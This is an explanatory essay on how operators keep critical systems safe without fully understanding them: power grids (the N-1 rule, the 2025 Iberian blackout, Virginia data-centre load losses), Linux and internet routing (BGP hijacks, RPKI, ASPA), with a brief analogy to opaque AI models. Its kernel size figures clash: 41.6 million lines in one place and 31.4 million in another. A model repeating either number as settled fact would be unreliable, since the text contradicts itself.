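# How operators keep critical systems safe when no one understands them end to end

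## Why no one fully understands the internet, an operating system or a power grid

The internet, computer and phone operating systems, and the electricity grid are critical systems, meaning that much else quickly stops working when they fail. Each grew over decades from the work of many separate organisations, and no person or team today can predict everything it will do. The operators who run these systems still keep them working nearly all the time, using practices such as limiting how hard equipment runs, introducing changes carefully, building barriers that stop failures from spreading, and investigating what went wrong after something breaks. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the same problem, because they release models whose behaviour they cannot work out in advance. They therefore have reason to ask which of the older practices work, and under what conditions.

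### Three systems without a master design

The internet carries data between networks with different owners. A network, or group of networks, under one routing policy is an *autonomous system*; it might belong to an internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. When a router receives a better path to a block of addresses from one neighbour, it stores the path and passes it on to its other neighbours. Routers repeat this step continually to keep the internet connected. BGP has changed little since engineers first described it in 1989. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, counted 83,739 autonomous systems on 8 May 2025 in *A Day in the Life of BGP* (2025), of which 72,181 were at the edge and carried no traffic for others.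 Nobody designed this layout; new networks join by making arrangements with networks already there.

An operating system shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among the programs that run on it. Its core, the *kernel*, controls the hardware, and every other program depends on it. Linux is the kernel in Android phones and most of the world's servers. Linus Torvalds began writing it in 1991 and still makes the final decision on each release, but thousands of company employees and volunteers supply the code, and maintainers oversee separate parts. The source passed 20 million lines in mid-2015. At the start of November 2026 it had 41.6 million, including 10.2 million lines of comments and blanks, according to Phoronix figures in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). More than half of the source consists of drivers, the code that operates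 particular devices, as Leemhuis noted in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, which means that much of the kernel's growth follows the hardware market more than any plan.

A power grid stores very little of the electricity it moves from generators to customers, so output has to match consumption every second. In Europe, 40 transmission system operators run the high-voltage lines across 36 countries, according to *From Baltic synchronisation to grid innovation* (2026) by ENTSO-E, their association. The largest part of this network is the Continental Europe Synchronous Area, where the alternating current runs in step at 50 cycles a second. It supplies over 400 million customers in 24 countries, according to Imperial College London's *Connecting European grids*. Its generators had a combined capacity of 667 gigawatts in 2009, according to Wikipedia's *Continental Europe Synchronous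 Area*. The area grew by connecting existing grids. National operators began linking theirs in the 1950s, Turkey joined in 2015, Ukraine and Moldova in 2022, and the three Baltic states in 2025.

### Four obstacles to complete understanding

The most obvious obstacle is size. Someone who read one line of kernel code every second, eight hours a day, every day, would need about three years to read all 31.4 million lines. Developers release a new version roughly every nine weeks, and Leemhuis put the average growth at 400,000 lines a version, so the reader would finish about seven million lines behind. Reading the code would also be far from enough to understand it. Christina Schulman, a reliability engineer at Google, said in the podcast episode *Embracing Complexity with Christina Schulman & Dr. Laura Maguire* that, as a rule of thumb, once a system no longer fits on one whiteboard, people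 do not understand the parts that are left off.

Even unlimited patience would not let anyone fully understand the internet, because ownership is divided and much of the relevant information is private. The operator of each autonomous system sets its routing policy for its own commercial and technical reasons and doesn't have to explain it to the others. There is not even an agreed list of routes. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026) compared the view from many observation points and found that the number of visible routes varied by around 50,000, out of roughly a million. One owner's decision can also change routing tables across the world, as happened on 1 November 2025 when the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 address blocks as part of an internal clean-up. Nothing in BGP stops an owner from flooding other networks with needless routes, so the system depends heavily on each owner's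 restraint.

Any description of these systems also goes out of date while someone is writing it. On the day Huston studied, chosen because it was uneventful, his router received about 993,000 route updates, but fewer than 5,000 address blocks appeared or vanished. Most of the other updates came from networks shifting traffic between paths, and they made no practical difference to where his router sent anything. The kernel changes more slowly, but its changes are more substantial. Corbet (2026), at the Linux news site LWN, counted 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers in version 7.0, released in April 2026, and 489 of those developers were first-time contributors. Torvalds has since accepted 19,671 changes in the opening phase of version 7.4 alone, an increase that Phoronix attributed largely to AI tools. Grids change only as fast as they can be built, yet European operators have added over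 16,000 kilometres of transmission infrastructure since 2010, according to ENTSO-E's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Even a small system with one owner and no changes could surprise its operators, because parts that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three, and engineers can test only a small fraction of these. APNIC gives an example from routing. A router can process only so many updates a second. If they arrive faster, it queues them, falls behind, and passes on paths that no longer exist. In the worst case, two or more routers then send traffic in a circle until it fills the links between them, which causes more outages and therefore more updates. Each router is working as designed, so testing any one of them alone would find no fault. Engineers call this a *cascade*, a failure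 that spreads because each part that fails puts more strain on those still working.

Schulman saw a similar pattern at Google, where most of the interesting large outages she had seen involved interactions between powerful systems that had to be very complex to do their jobs. She argued that past a certain point, engineers cannot predict or prevent such interactions and need good ways to contain them. This is one engineer's recollection, not a count of outages, but it suggests that many of the worst failures would have happened even with more testing of individual parts.

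### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on interactions of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The meltdown resulted from a combination of faults, none of which would have been a disaster alone. A relief valve stuck open, a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed.

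Perrow sorted technologies by two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and operators cannot see or understand at the time. It has *tight coupling* if one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes, so that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that some serious accidents are unavoidable in a system with both properties. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, and he accepted that they might be rare.

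Perrow gave two further reasons to be pessimistic about remedies. First, safety devices are parts too, so adding them creates new interactions. Second, complex interactions call for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, so it calls for central control and drilled responses. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), of the University of California, Berkeley, granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in theory and experience. But they pointed to a few organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled operations every day with very few errors. They studied three cases: the control of Pacific Gas & Electric's grid in California, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers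 came to call such organisations *high-reliability organisations*.

The carriers were the most surprising case. Almost the entire crew changed about every forty months, many sailors were about twenty, and the work was so intricate that "no one, on or off the ship," could know every task it required. To cope, crews trained constantly, with nearly everyone teaching one job while learning another, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Crews changed a procedure only after some unit had shown in the field that the new way was better.

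The carriers were also relevant to Perrow's dilemma about centralised and decentralised control. A carrier has a steep formal chain of command, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt everything on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm. Authority shifted with the situation, so the ship could be centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

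These cases are limited evidence. The researchers chose them for their good records and did not look for organisations that had the same habits and failed anyway. The three cases also differed in their methods, since the grid company and the air traffic controllers relied on stable teams and long experience, which the Navy did without. The closest thing to a comparison came when one carrier had its training period cut by two weeks to save money, and Rochlin and colleagues reported visibly higher risks to crew and equipment. That is suggestive, but it is one ship, and the observers knew about the cut.

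In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test of the high-reliability school's claim that good organisation could make a hazardous technology extremely safe. He chose the American nuclear arsenal because its record looked extraordinarily good. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, so if the claim was right, the arsenal should have provided evidence for it. Sagan instead found a string of close calls in formerly classified archives. Nuclear-armed bombers had strayed into the Soviet warning net, and Air Force officers had tampered with missiles to be able to launch them without orders.

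One of his cases, the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, shows how a safety measure can become a hazard. The bomber was circling an American missile-warning radar so that its crew could report whether the base had been attacked if commanders lost contact with it. It also carried nuclear weapons. When a fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out and the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and a weapon had detonated, commanders would have lost the radar and the backup observer at the same moment, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

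Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Suppose a safety device fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Two such devices with unrelated faults will fail together once in a million times. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both devices, the pair will fail about eleven times in a million. That is still far better than one device alone, but about eleven times as often as an engineer who assumed unrelated faults would expect.

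Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the archives better. His conference abstract *Limits of safety* lists three conditions that limit safety. Complexity lets redundant devices hide common-mode failures, tight coupling makes one failure cause others, and the narrow interests of an organisation's members limit what it learns from its near-accidents. Luck would explain why the close calls went no further just as well as the high-reliability view does. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns against inferring a low risk of nuclear detonation from the record since 1945.

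Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow's does not specify how often accidents should happen, so a long period without one does not count against it, and a believer in high reliability can always say after an accident that the organisation had let its standards slip. For grid operators, the theories conflict less than they seem to, because some accidents can be unavoidable while good practice still makes accidents much less frequent. Operators do well to keep Perrow and Sagan's suspicion that any safeguard may introduce failures of its own.

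### Systems that always run with flaws

Both sides of that argument treat an accident as a break in normal running. Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago who studied safety in medicine, took a closer look at the normal running. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, set out eighteen short claims about hospitals, transport, power generation and similar systems. The central one is that they are never free of faults. They always contain several *latent defects*, faults that are already present and do no harm until particular conditions occur. Clearing out all of them would cost too much, and it is hard to see beforehand which ones could contribute to an accident. Since the system has many layers of defence, one fault seldom gets through, and a catastrophe needs several to line up. (For that reason Cook also rejected the search for a single "root cause", which many investigators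 still defend.)

A complex system is therefore always running partly broken. It keeps going because it has spare parts and backups, and because people adjust it. In Cook's examples, they move vulnerable parts out of harm's way, put scarce staff or equipment where they expect heavy demand, prepare a way to retreat, and watch for early signs of trouble so that they can cut back in an orderly way. Most such adjustments are routine and go unnoticed. Cook argues that safety consists of these adjustments and would decay if people stopped making them.

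Cook's treatise is a few pages long, with two footnotes and no data, so its claims are best read as well-informed hypotheses. Cook argued that a low accident rate encourages people to adopt new technology that prevents small, frequent failures but can cause large, rare ones. Because the large failures are rare, several more changes may be made before the first one happens, making it hard to tell which change caused it. This complicates later judgements about evidence, since a practice can look successful for years because of the small failures it prevents.

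### Opaque models, and what counts as holding up

An *opaque model* is an AI model whose behaviour no one can reliably predict by inspecting its code or its learned numbers. The large language models behind today's chatbots contain billions of these numbers, which a training process sets automatically. Developers can look up every number but cannot tell how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request. They are in a similar position to grid and network operators, who also have to keep a system safe without fully understanding how it behaves.

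A practice from the older systems has held up if it meets three criteria. It must work without a full model of the system, since nobody has one. There must be evidence that it makes failures rarer, smaller or shorter. And the conditions it depends on must be known, because a practice that works on a power grid for unknown reasons may not work elsewhere.

Operators can try to make failures rarer, smaller or shorter, but a practice that improves one of these can worsen another. Joining national grids, for example, makes local shortages rarer because each country can draw on its neighbours' power stations. But a disturbance at one point then registers across the whole synchronous area, as Wikipedia's *European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity* notes, so the occasional failure can be far larger.

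The carrier crews' right to stop flight operations shows how the yardstick works. It meets the first condition because a sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck can call a stop without understanding the ship. It falls short on the second because the Berkeley researchers saw the rule on ships that were already doing well, and had no figures for accidents with and without it. It does fairly well on the third: the sailor must be able to see the danger, stopping must be safer than carrying on, and nobody may be punished for a false alarm.

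## Operating limits and spare capacity on power grids

Lightning, a falling tree, a software fault or a badly tightened bolt can put a power line out of service. Operators cannot predict which will come next, but whatever the cause, the power that the line was carrying shifts to other lines almost at once. Operators therefore prepare for the loss and largely ignore the cause. They run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after losing any single line, generator or other element. This is the *N-1 rule*, where N is the number of elements in service.

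### How the N-1 rule works

Suppose three identical lines join a group of power stations to a city. Each can carry 500 megawatts (MW), and they share the flow equally. Together they could deliver 1,500 MW, but if one failed at that level, the other two would have to carry 750 MW each. They would overheat, protective equipment would disconnect them, and the city would lose its supply. At 1,000 MW, each line carries about 333 MW, and after a failure the remaining two carry 500 MW each, which is their limit. The operator therefore allows 1,000 MW and leaves a third of the capacity idle. The idle share is smaller on a grid with more parallel lines. With ten such lines, it would be a tenth.

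Power divides among real lines according to their electrical properties, so one line can overload while its neighbour still has room. Operators therefore need a computer to work out the effect of losing part of the grid. Every few minutes, control-room software uses measurements of voltages, flows and switch positions to estimate the present state of the network. It then simulates each *contingency*, a loss that the operator has decided to guard against, by removing the affected element from a model of the grid and recalculating the flows and voltages in the rest.

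If any simulated grid exceeds its limits, the operators change the real grid before anything has failed. The usual remedy is *re-dispatch*, in which they tell a generator on one side of the threatened line to produce less and one on the other side to produce more. With 1,100 MW flowing in the three-line example, the simulation would put 550 MW on each surviving line, so the operators would move 100 MW of production to the city's side. Operators can also reroute power by switching lines in or out and, if nothing else works, disconnect some customers.

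After an actual loss, operators recalculate the limits so that the weakened grid can survive another. In the example, the two remaining lines are now allowed to carry only 500 MW between them, so the operator has to find another 500 MW near the city. North American standards give operators at most 30 minutes to get back within limits whose breach could bring down the grid across a wide area. Until they do, a second failure could start a cascade.

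Guarding against the loss of every possible pair of elements would be much harder than guarding against every single loss, because there are far more pairs, and it would leave much more equipment idle. Besides single losses, operators usually guard only against the pairs they have reason to fear losing together, such as two circuits on the same towers. Otherwise they assume that elements fail one at a time, though a common cause can disable several at once.

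Under the N-1 rule, operators do not need to predict what will cause a failure, but they do need to simulate its effects accurately. The simulation must start from correct measurements and include how the rest of the equipment will react when a line fails. Faulty monitoring contributed to the 2003 North American blackout by leaving operators unaware that their grid was no longer secure. In the two cases below, knowing how equipment will react matters more.

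### Automatic layers behind the rule

Some losses are larger than any on the list, and many events happen too fast for people to respond. Grids therefore have several automatic defences, each of which takes a fixed action based on a simple measurement.

The most useful measurement is frequency. When a power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power for a moment, and the extra energy comes out of the remaining spinning generators. These generators slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole synchronous area. Whatever the cause, a falling frequency means too little generation and a rising one means too much. Controls on many generators raise or lower output within seconds. Continental Europe keeps 3,000 MW of this fastest reserve, roughly the output of two of its largest nuclear units. Slower reserves take over within minutes, which frees the fast reserve for the next loss.

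*Protective relays* guard against faults such as short circuits by measuring current and voltage at a line or machine and opening a circuit breaker when the readings cross a set threshold, often in less than a tenth of a second. This protects the equipment and isolates the fault, but it also shifts the load elsewhere. Disconnecting an overloaded line can therefore overload others and spread the failure.

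If the frequency keeps falling despite the reserves, *automatic load shedding* disconnects blocks of customers to save the supply to everyone else. In continental Europe the main stages begin at 49 hertz, 1 hertz below normal. Load shedding works for any shortage of generation, including one nobody foresaw, but not for every kind of failure. It didn't prevent the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

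### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it was the European system's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy only moves back and forth as the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers build up and collapse. This flow, called *reactive power*, does no lasting work but strongly affects voltage. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel far, so each region has to balance its own. Long high-voltage lines absorb it when heavily loaded and supply it when lightly loaded, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage.

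The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Later that morning and just after noon, power swung back and forth between parts of the European grid. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure for these swings, which included cutting Spain's exports to France, and the swings died down. But the measures also reduced the load on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

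Operators could have lowered the voltage with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of these during the oscillations, when the voltage was sometimes too low. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. Staff in Spain had to switch the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

Generators did less to control voltage than the grid needed. Many wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in a constant ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even when the voltage was already too high. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that the law did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control until Spain changed the procedure in June 2025.

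Conventional power stations had a duty to control voltage, but the rules required them to meet their reactive-power target only 75% of the time. The rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short, and some stations did fall short. pv magazine reported that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were providing.

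Spain left little margin between its upper voltage limit and the level at which generators could disconnect. It allowed up to 435 kilovolts (kV) on its 400 kV network, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Meyer-Tien explained in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators in Spain could disconnect to protect themselves at 435 or 440 kV. Some power stations could therefore disconnect while the voltage was still within the permitted range. Many plants also had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

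The collapse took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

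Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more plants reached their disconnection thresholds. Small rooftop solar units appear to have disconnected as well. This cascade spread through rising voltage, whereas the one in the three-line example spread through overloaded lines.

The three early losses in the table total 2,010 MW, well below the 3,000 MW of fast reserve that continental Europe keeps for sudden shortages. If voltage had held steady, the grid should have been able to replace that much power. More backup of the usual kind would probably not have helped. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that even twice as much interconnection capacity would not have prevented the blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

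As generation disappeared, the frequency eventually fell, and load shedding, the last automatic defence, began in both countries. It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because a shortage of power was by then only part of the problem. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage, since it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. The separation from France kept the rest of Europe's grid running, and operators had restored supply by 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain.

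Even the system for grading incidents fit this blackout poorly. The final report found, in a passage reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), that the voltage in Spain had been more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. Under ENTSO-E's criteria, high voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations earlier in the day had not breached any criterion either.

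The defences dealt mainly with overloaded lines and missing generation, the failures that engineers knew best. Excessive voltage received less attention. The controls for it were slow and manual, and there was no automatic last resort comparable to load shedding. The expert panel recommended wider duties to control voltage, better protection settings and defence plans that can cope with fast voltage changes. It noted that the technology already exists. Some doubt remains about how the collapse began. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as admitting that it could not explain some of the generators' disconnections, because their owners had no fault recordings.

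### Data centres that disconnect together

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, and on 10 July 2024 centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid together. The event began with a routine fault, when a lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Because many faults clear by themselves, automatic equipment tried three times from each end to restore the line. This fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that the relays had cleared each short circuit correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds.

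The data centres' own controls disconnected the load. Computers are sensitive to dips in voltage, so data centres switch to batteries during a disturbance and normally return to grid power within moments. Many also count the dips, and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying there until someone reconnects the site by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and did not return for hours.

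The loss was spread over about 60 connection points, which dropped between 2 and 85 MW each (Bauer 2025, *Data Center Event*), so no single site would have alarmed a planner. But similar settings made them act as one very large customer. A contingency list might have included the failure of that 230 kV line, but the simulation would have shown the data centres still running. This is a common-mode failure of the kind Sagan described, caused by a safeguard that worked well for each data centre.

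This kind of failure was also unfamiliar. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, which lowers the frequency, but losing a large load raises the frequency and the voltage. The effect in 2024 was mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against the North American standard of 60, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025.

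The next one, on 22 July 2026, was much larger. A conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230 kV line in the area. The utility, Dominion Energy, said the apparent cause was incorrectly tightened bolts, an example of a latent defect. Its relays cleared the fault as designed, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect about a minute later. Total demand on the regional grid fell by about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss in the history of its operator, PJM.

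The grid nonetheless stayed up. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. This is good evidence that reserves and automatic controls work, since they coped with an event missing from the planners' models. The trend is less reassuring, because the losses had more than doubled in two years. The second wave also resembled the start of the Iberian collapse, in which high voltage caused disconnections that raised the voltage further.

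PJM had faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their owners had set the electronics. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for these plants to stay connected, or *ride through*. No equivalent guidelines applied to data centres, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

NERC first issued recommendations to grid companies in September 2025, after finding that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses (NERC, 2026). The companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures, so on 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). The alert set out seven actions, including collecting better models of how data centres behave and monitoring them more closely. Companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions by 3 August,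 but faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The first set passed its final industry ballot in October and would cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

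This first set covers connection requirements and the data that planners need for their simulations. It should let planners add the missing contingency to their lists, but it will not stop data centres from disconnecting. NERC expects to add minimum ride-through requirements in 2027, about three years after the first Virginia event. Ahead of those requirements, PJM asked FERC on 16 November 2026 to approve its own rules for keeping data centres connected during disturbances.

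### Whether spare capacity lasts

Engineers usually respond to a blackout by strengthening whatever failed. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman, who study blackouts with methods from physics, have argued that grids tend to use up the safety this adds. They start from North American records from 1984 to 1998, in which large blackouts were much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Blackout sizes roughly followed a *power law*, meaning that the probability density was proportional to size raised to a fixed negative power. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) gives that power as between −1.3 and −2.0, and describes a similar pattern in seven years of European data.

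With exponents in that range, a blackout at least ten times as large is only about two to ten times as rare. A few very large events would then account for much of the total harm, and operators could learn little about a grid's risk from its record over a quiet decade.

To explain the pattern, the three researchers proposed that grids organise themselves into a critical state, as a sandpile keeps returning to the slope at which the next grain may cause a slide of any size. As demand grows and owners try to get more from their equipment, lines run closer to their limits until a blackout occurs. Engineers then reinforce the parts involved, which restores some margin, but growing demand and pressure on costs use it up again. The researchers built this cycle into a computer model called OPA, which produced blackouts with a similar spread of sizes.

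If small blackouts prompt reinforcement of the grid, measures that prevent them could backfire. The grid may then run under greater strain and have larger blackouts when it does fail. Cook made a similar point about technologies that replace frequent small failures with rare large ones.

The N-1 rule limits this process but does not prevent it. In the three-line example, the grid complies with the rule at both 500 MW and 1,000 MW. At 500 MW it could lose two lines and still supply the city, whereas at 1,000 MW it could lose only one. Growing demand can therefore remove all the protection against a double failure without anyone breaking the rule.

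Other researchers dispute the explanation for the heavy tail more than the tail itself. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes the pattern to the sizes of cities, which also roughly follow a power law. A failure that cuts off a huge city causes a huge blackout, even if the grid is not in a critical state. The paper also notes that better statistical methods, which focus on the largest events, give a less extreme tail than a simple fit to all the data. If city sizes explain the pattern, reinforcing the grid could make blackouts rarer, and that gain would not necessarily disappear.

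*Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) finds too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves in the way Carreras and colleagues proposed. Some simulations produce a different pattern, in which most blackouts are either very small or very large. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model can produce either pattern, depending on how much overload its lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. A model's match with the historical record is therefore weak evidence that it explains the cause correctly.

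The claim that margins get used up is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most plausible where only custom protects the margin. Operators can protect a margin by writing it into a limit that still applies as demand grows. The N-1 rule does this for the loss of any single component. Spain's voltage limit protected the margin poorly because it allowed the grid to run right up to the voltage at which generators could disconnect.

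## Checks between networks on the internet

Grid operators can simulate the loss of a line because they have a model of their own area, and they can give orders to the generators in it. No one has a model of the whole internet or authority over it, so each network's operators decide which of their neighbours' route announcements to accept, using rules they can apply on their own.

### How a false route wins

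BGP announcements are about blocks of addresses, called *prefixes*. An address in the older format, IPv4, has 32 binary digits. A prefix written /22 fixes the first 22 digits and leaves ten free, so it covers 1,024 addresses. A /24 covers 256.

Suppose a university announces its /22 to its internet provider. The provider stores the route, adds its own number to the *path* (the list of networks that the route has crossed), and announces the result to its neighbours, which do the same. A router with several routes to the same prefix normally picks the one that best suits its owner's commercial arrangements, and breaks ties by choosing the shortest path. BGP itself does not show whether the university holds those addresses or whether the path is genuine. Operators know their own contracts but not those of a network three steps away, so they have to take most announcements on trust.

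If another network also announces the university's /22, by mistake or on purpose, it has *hijacked* the prefix. Routers close to the false origin tend to choose the false route, while others keep the true one. If the other network instead announces a /24 from inside the /22, every router that accepts this route uses it for all traffic to those 256 addresses, because routers choose the most specific route that covers an address, however long the path.

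On 25 April 1997, a router at a small American provider, AS7007, took in much of the internet's routing table, split it into /24s and announced them as its own. Traffic for large parts of the internet went to the provider, which could not carry it, and some of the false routes remained after engineers unplugged the router. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a /24 from inside YouTube's /22 to discard its own customers' requests, but its international provider passed the route on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

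A *route leak* happens when a network passes a route to other networks that were not meant to receive it. Customers pay providers to reach the whole internet, while *peers* exchange traffic for their own customers, usually without payment. A network should therefore pass routes from a provider or peer only to its own customers. Suppose a company buys access from two providers, North and South. If it passes North's routes to South, South may start sending its traffic for North through the company's much smaller links. In *RFC 9234*, an internet standard on leaks, Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues attribute most leaks to wrong or missing filters and poor coordination between networks.

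### Six checks a network can make alone

The oldest defence is to filter customer routes. A provider lists the prefixes that each customer may announce, and its routers discard anything else. Such a filter at Pakistan Telecom's provider would have stopped the YouTube route. Filters work well for a customer with a few prefixes, but they are hard to maintain for one with thousands of customers of its own. Operators also often build them from public registries, which contain outdated entries.

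A simpler filter checks the path of each route. A small customer has no reason to offer a route through a global carrier, so a provider can treat any such route as a leak. *Indian backbones need AS_PATH filters* (2026) urges India's large carriers to filter on paths, and attributes the lack of attention to routing security partly to how little the industry shares about its incidents.

A *maximum-prefix limit* is a cruder check. If a neighbour normally announces 200 routes, an operator might set a limit of 400, and the router closes the connection when the count goes higher. Like a protective relay on a power line, it reacts to one simple measurement, whatever the cause. It can stop a flood like the one from AS7007 but will miss a single stolen /24. Closing the connection also cuts off the neighbour's good routes, and an operator who forgets to raise the limit as the neighbour grows can cause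 an outage.

The *Resource Public Key Infrastructure*, or RPKI, replaces informal lists with signed ones. The holder of a prefix signs a record of which autonomous system may announce it and how specific the announcement may be. Other networks download these records, and their routers check each incoming route against them, which is called *origin validation*. A route is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the prefix but none matches, and unknown if no record covers the prefix. Operators who use the check typically discard invalid routes and accept the rest. If the university signs a record that allows only its own /22, a stranger's /24 is invalid both because it has the wrong origin and because it is too specific.

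Origin validation checks only where the path begins. A hijacker can pass by inventing a path that starts at the university, and a leaked route passes because its origin is genuine. Errors in the records can also cause outages. According to *New Milestones in RPKI ROV Adoption* (Kloots, 2024), an intruder logged in to Orange España's registry account in January 2024 with the leaked password "ripeadmin" and changed its records, which made many of the company's routes invalid and caused an outage. North Korea knocked its whole internet offline with a misconfigured record, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*.

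The *only to customer* attribute is meant to prevent leaks, and *BGP Role model*, by Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang, explains how it works. Operators configure each connection with the neighbour's role, such as customer, provider or peer. When North gives the company a route, North's router attaches a mark containing North's number, and from then on the route may go only to customers. The company's router should therefore refuse to send it to South. If that router is too old to follow the rule, South's router can still discard the route, because a marked route should never arrive from a customer. Routers also compare roles when they connect and refuse the connection if the two sides disagree, which exposes a misunderstanding before it can cause a leak. But nobody signs the mark, so an attacker can remove it.

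With *Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA), each autonomous system publishes a signed list of its providers. When South receives North's route from the company, every earlier step on the path should have gone from a customer up to its provider. North's list does not name the company as a provider, so South can discard the route. APNIC (2026) points out that if South does not check, a network further along the path still can.

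ASPA also makes invented paths harder to use. A hijacker who claims a direct link to the university is not on the university's list of providers, and inserting a real provider makes the path longer, so other networks are less likely to choose it. But Zhang and Herdes note in *ASPA* that a provider can still deceive its own customers by inventing a link between peers, since the lists cover only providers. They also warn that if a network leaves a real provider off its list, others may drop its traffic.

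An operator can run these checks without a map of the internet. It needs to know its own customers and contracts, count incoming routes, and download publicly available records. Grid operators need much more than this to apply the N-1 rule.

### How far false routes still travel

Signed origins first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). By 26 July 2026, 67% of all prefixes had a record, according to Hurricane Electric figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*. Much of the recent growth came from China, where coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to the network-monitoring company Kentik.

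Fewer networks check the records than sign them. In Indonesia, records covered 90.6% of IPv4 routes by late 2025, but the filtering rate was just over 22%. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) explains that signing is easy and low-risk, but operators worry that filtering will drop legitimate traffic. Ipregistry cites measurements in which 12.3% of autonomous systems had full protection from origin validation and 36.2% did not validate at all.

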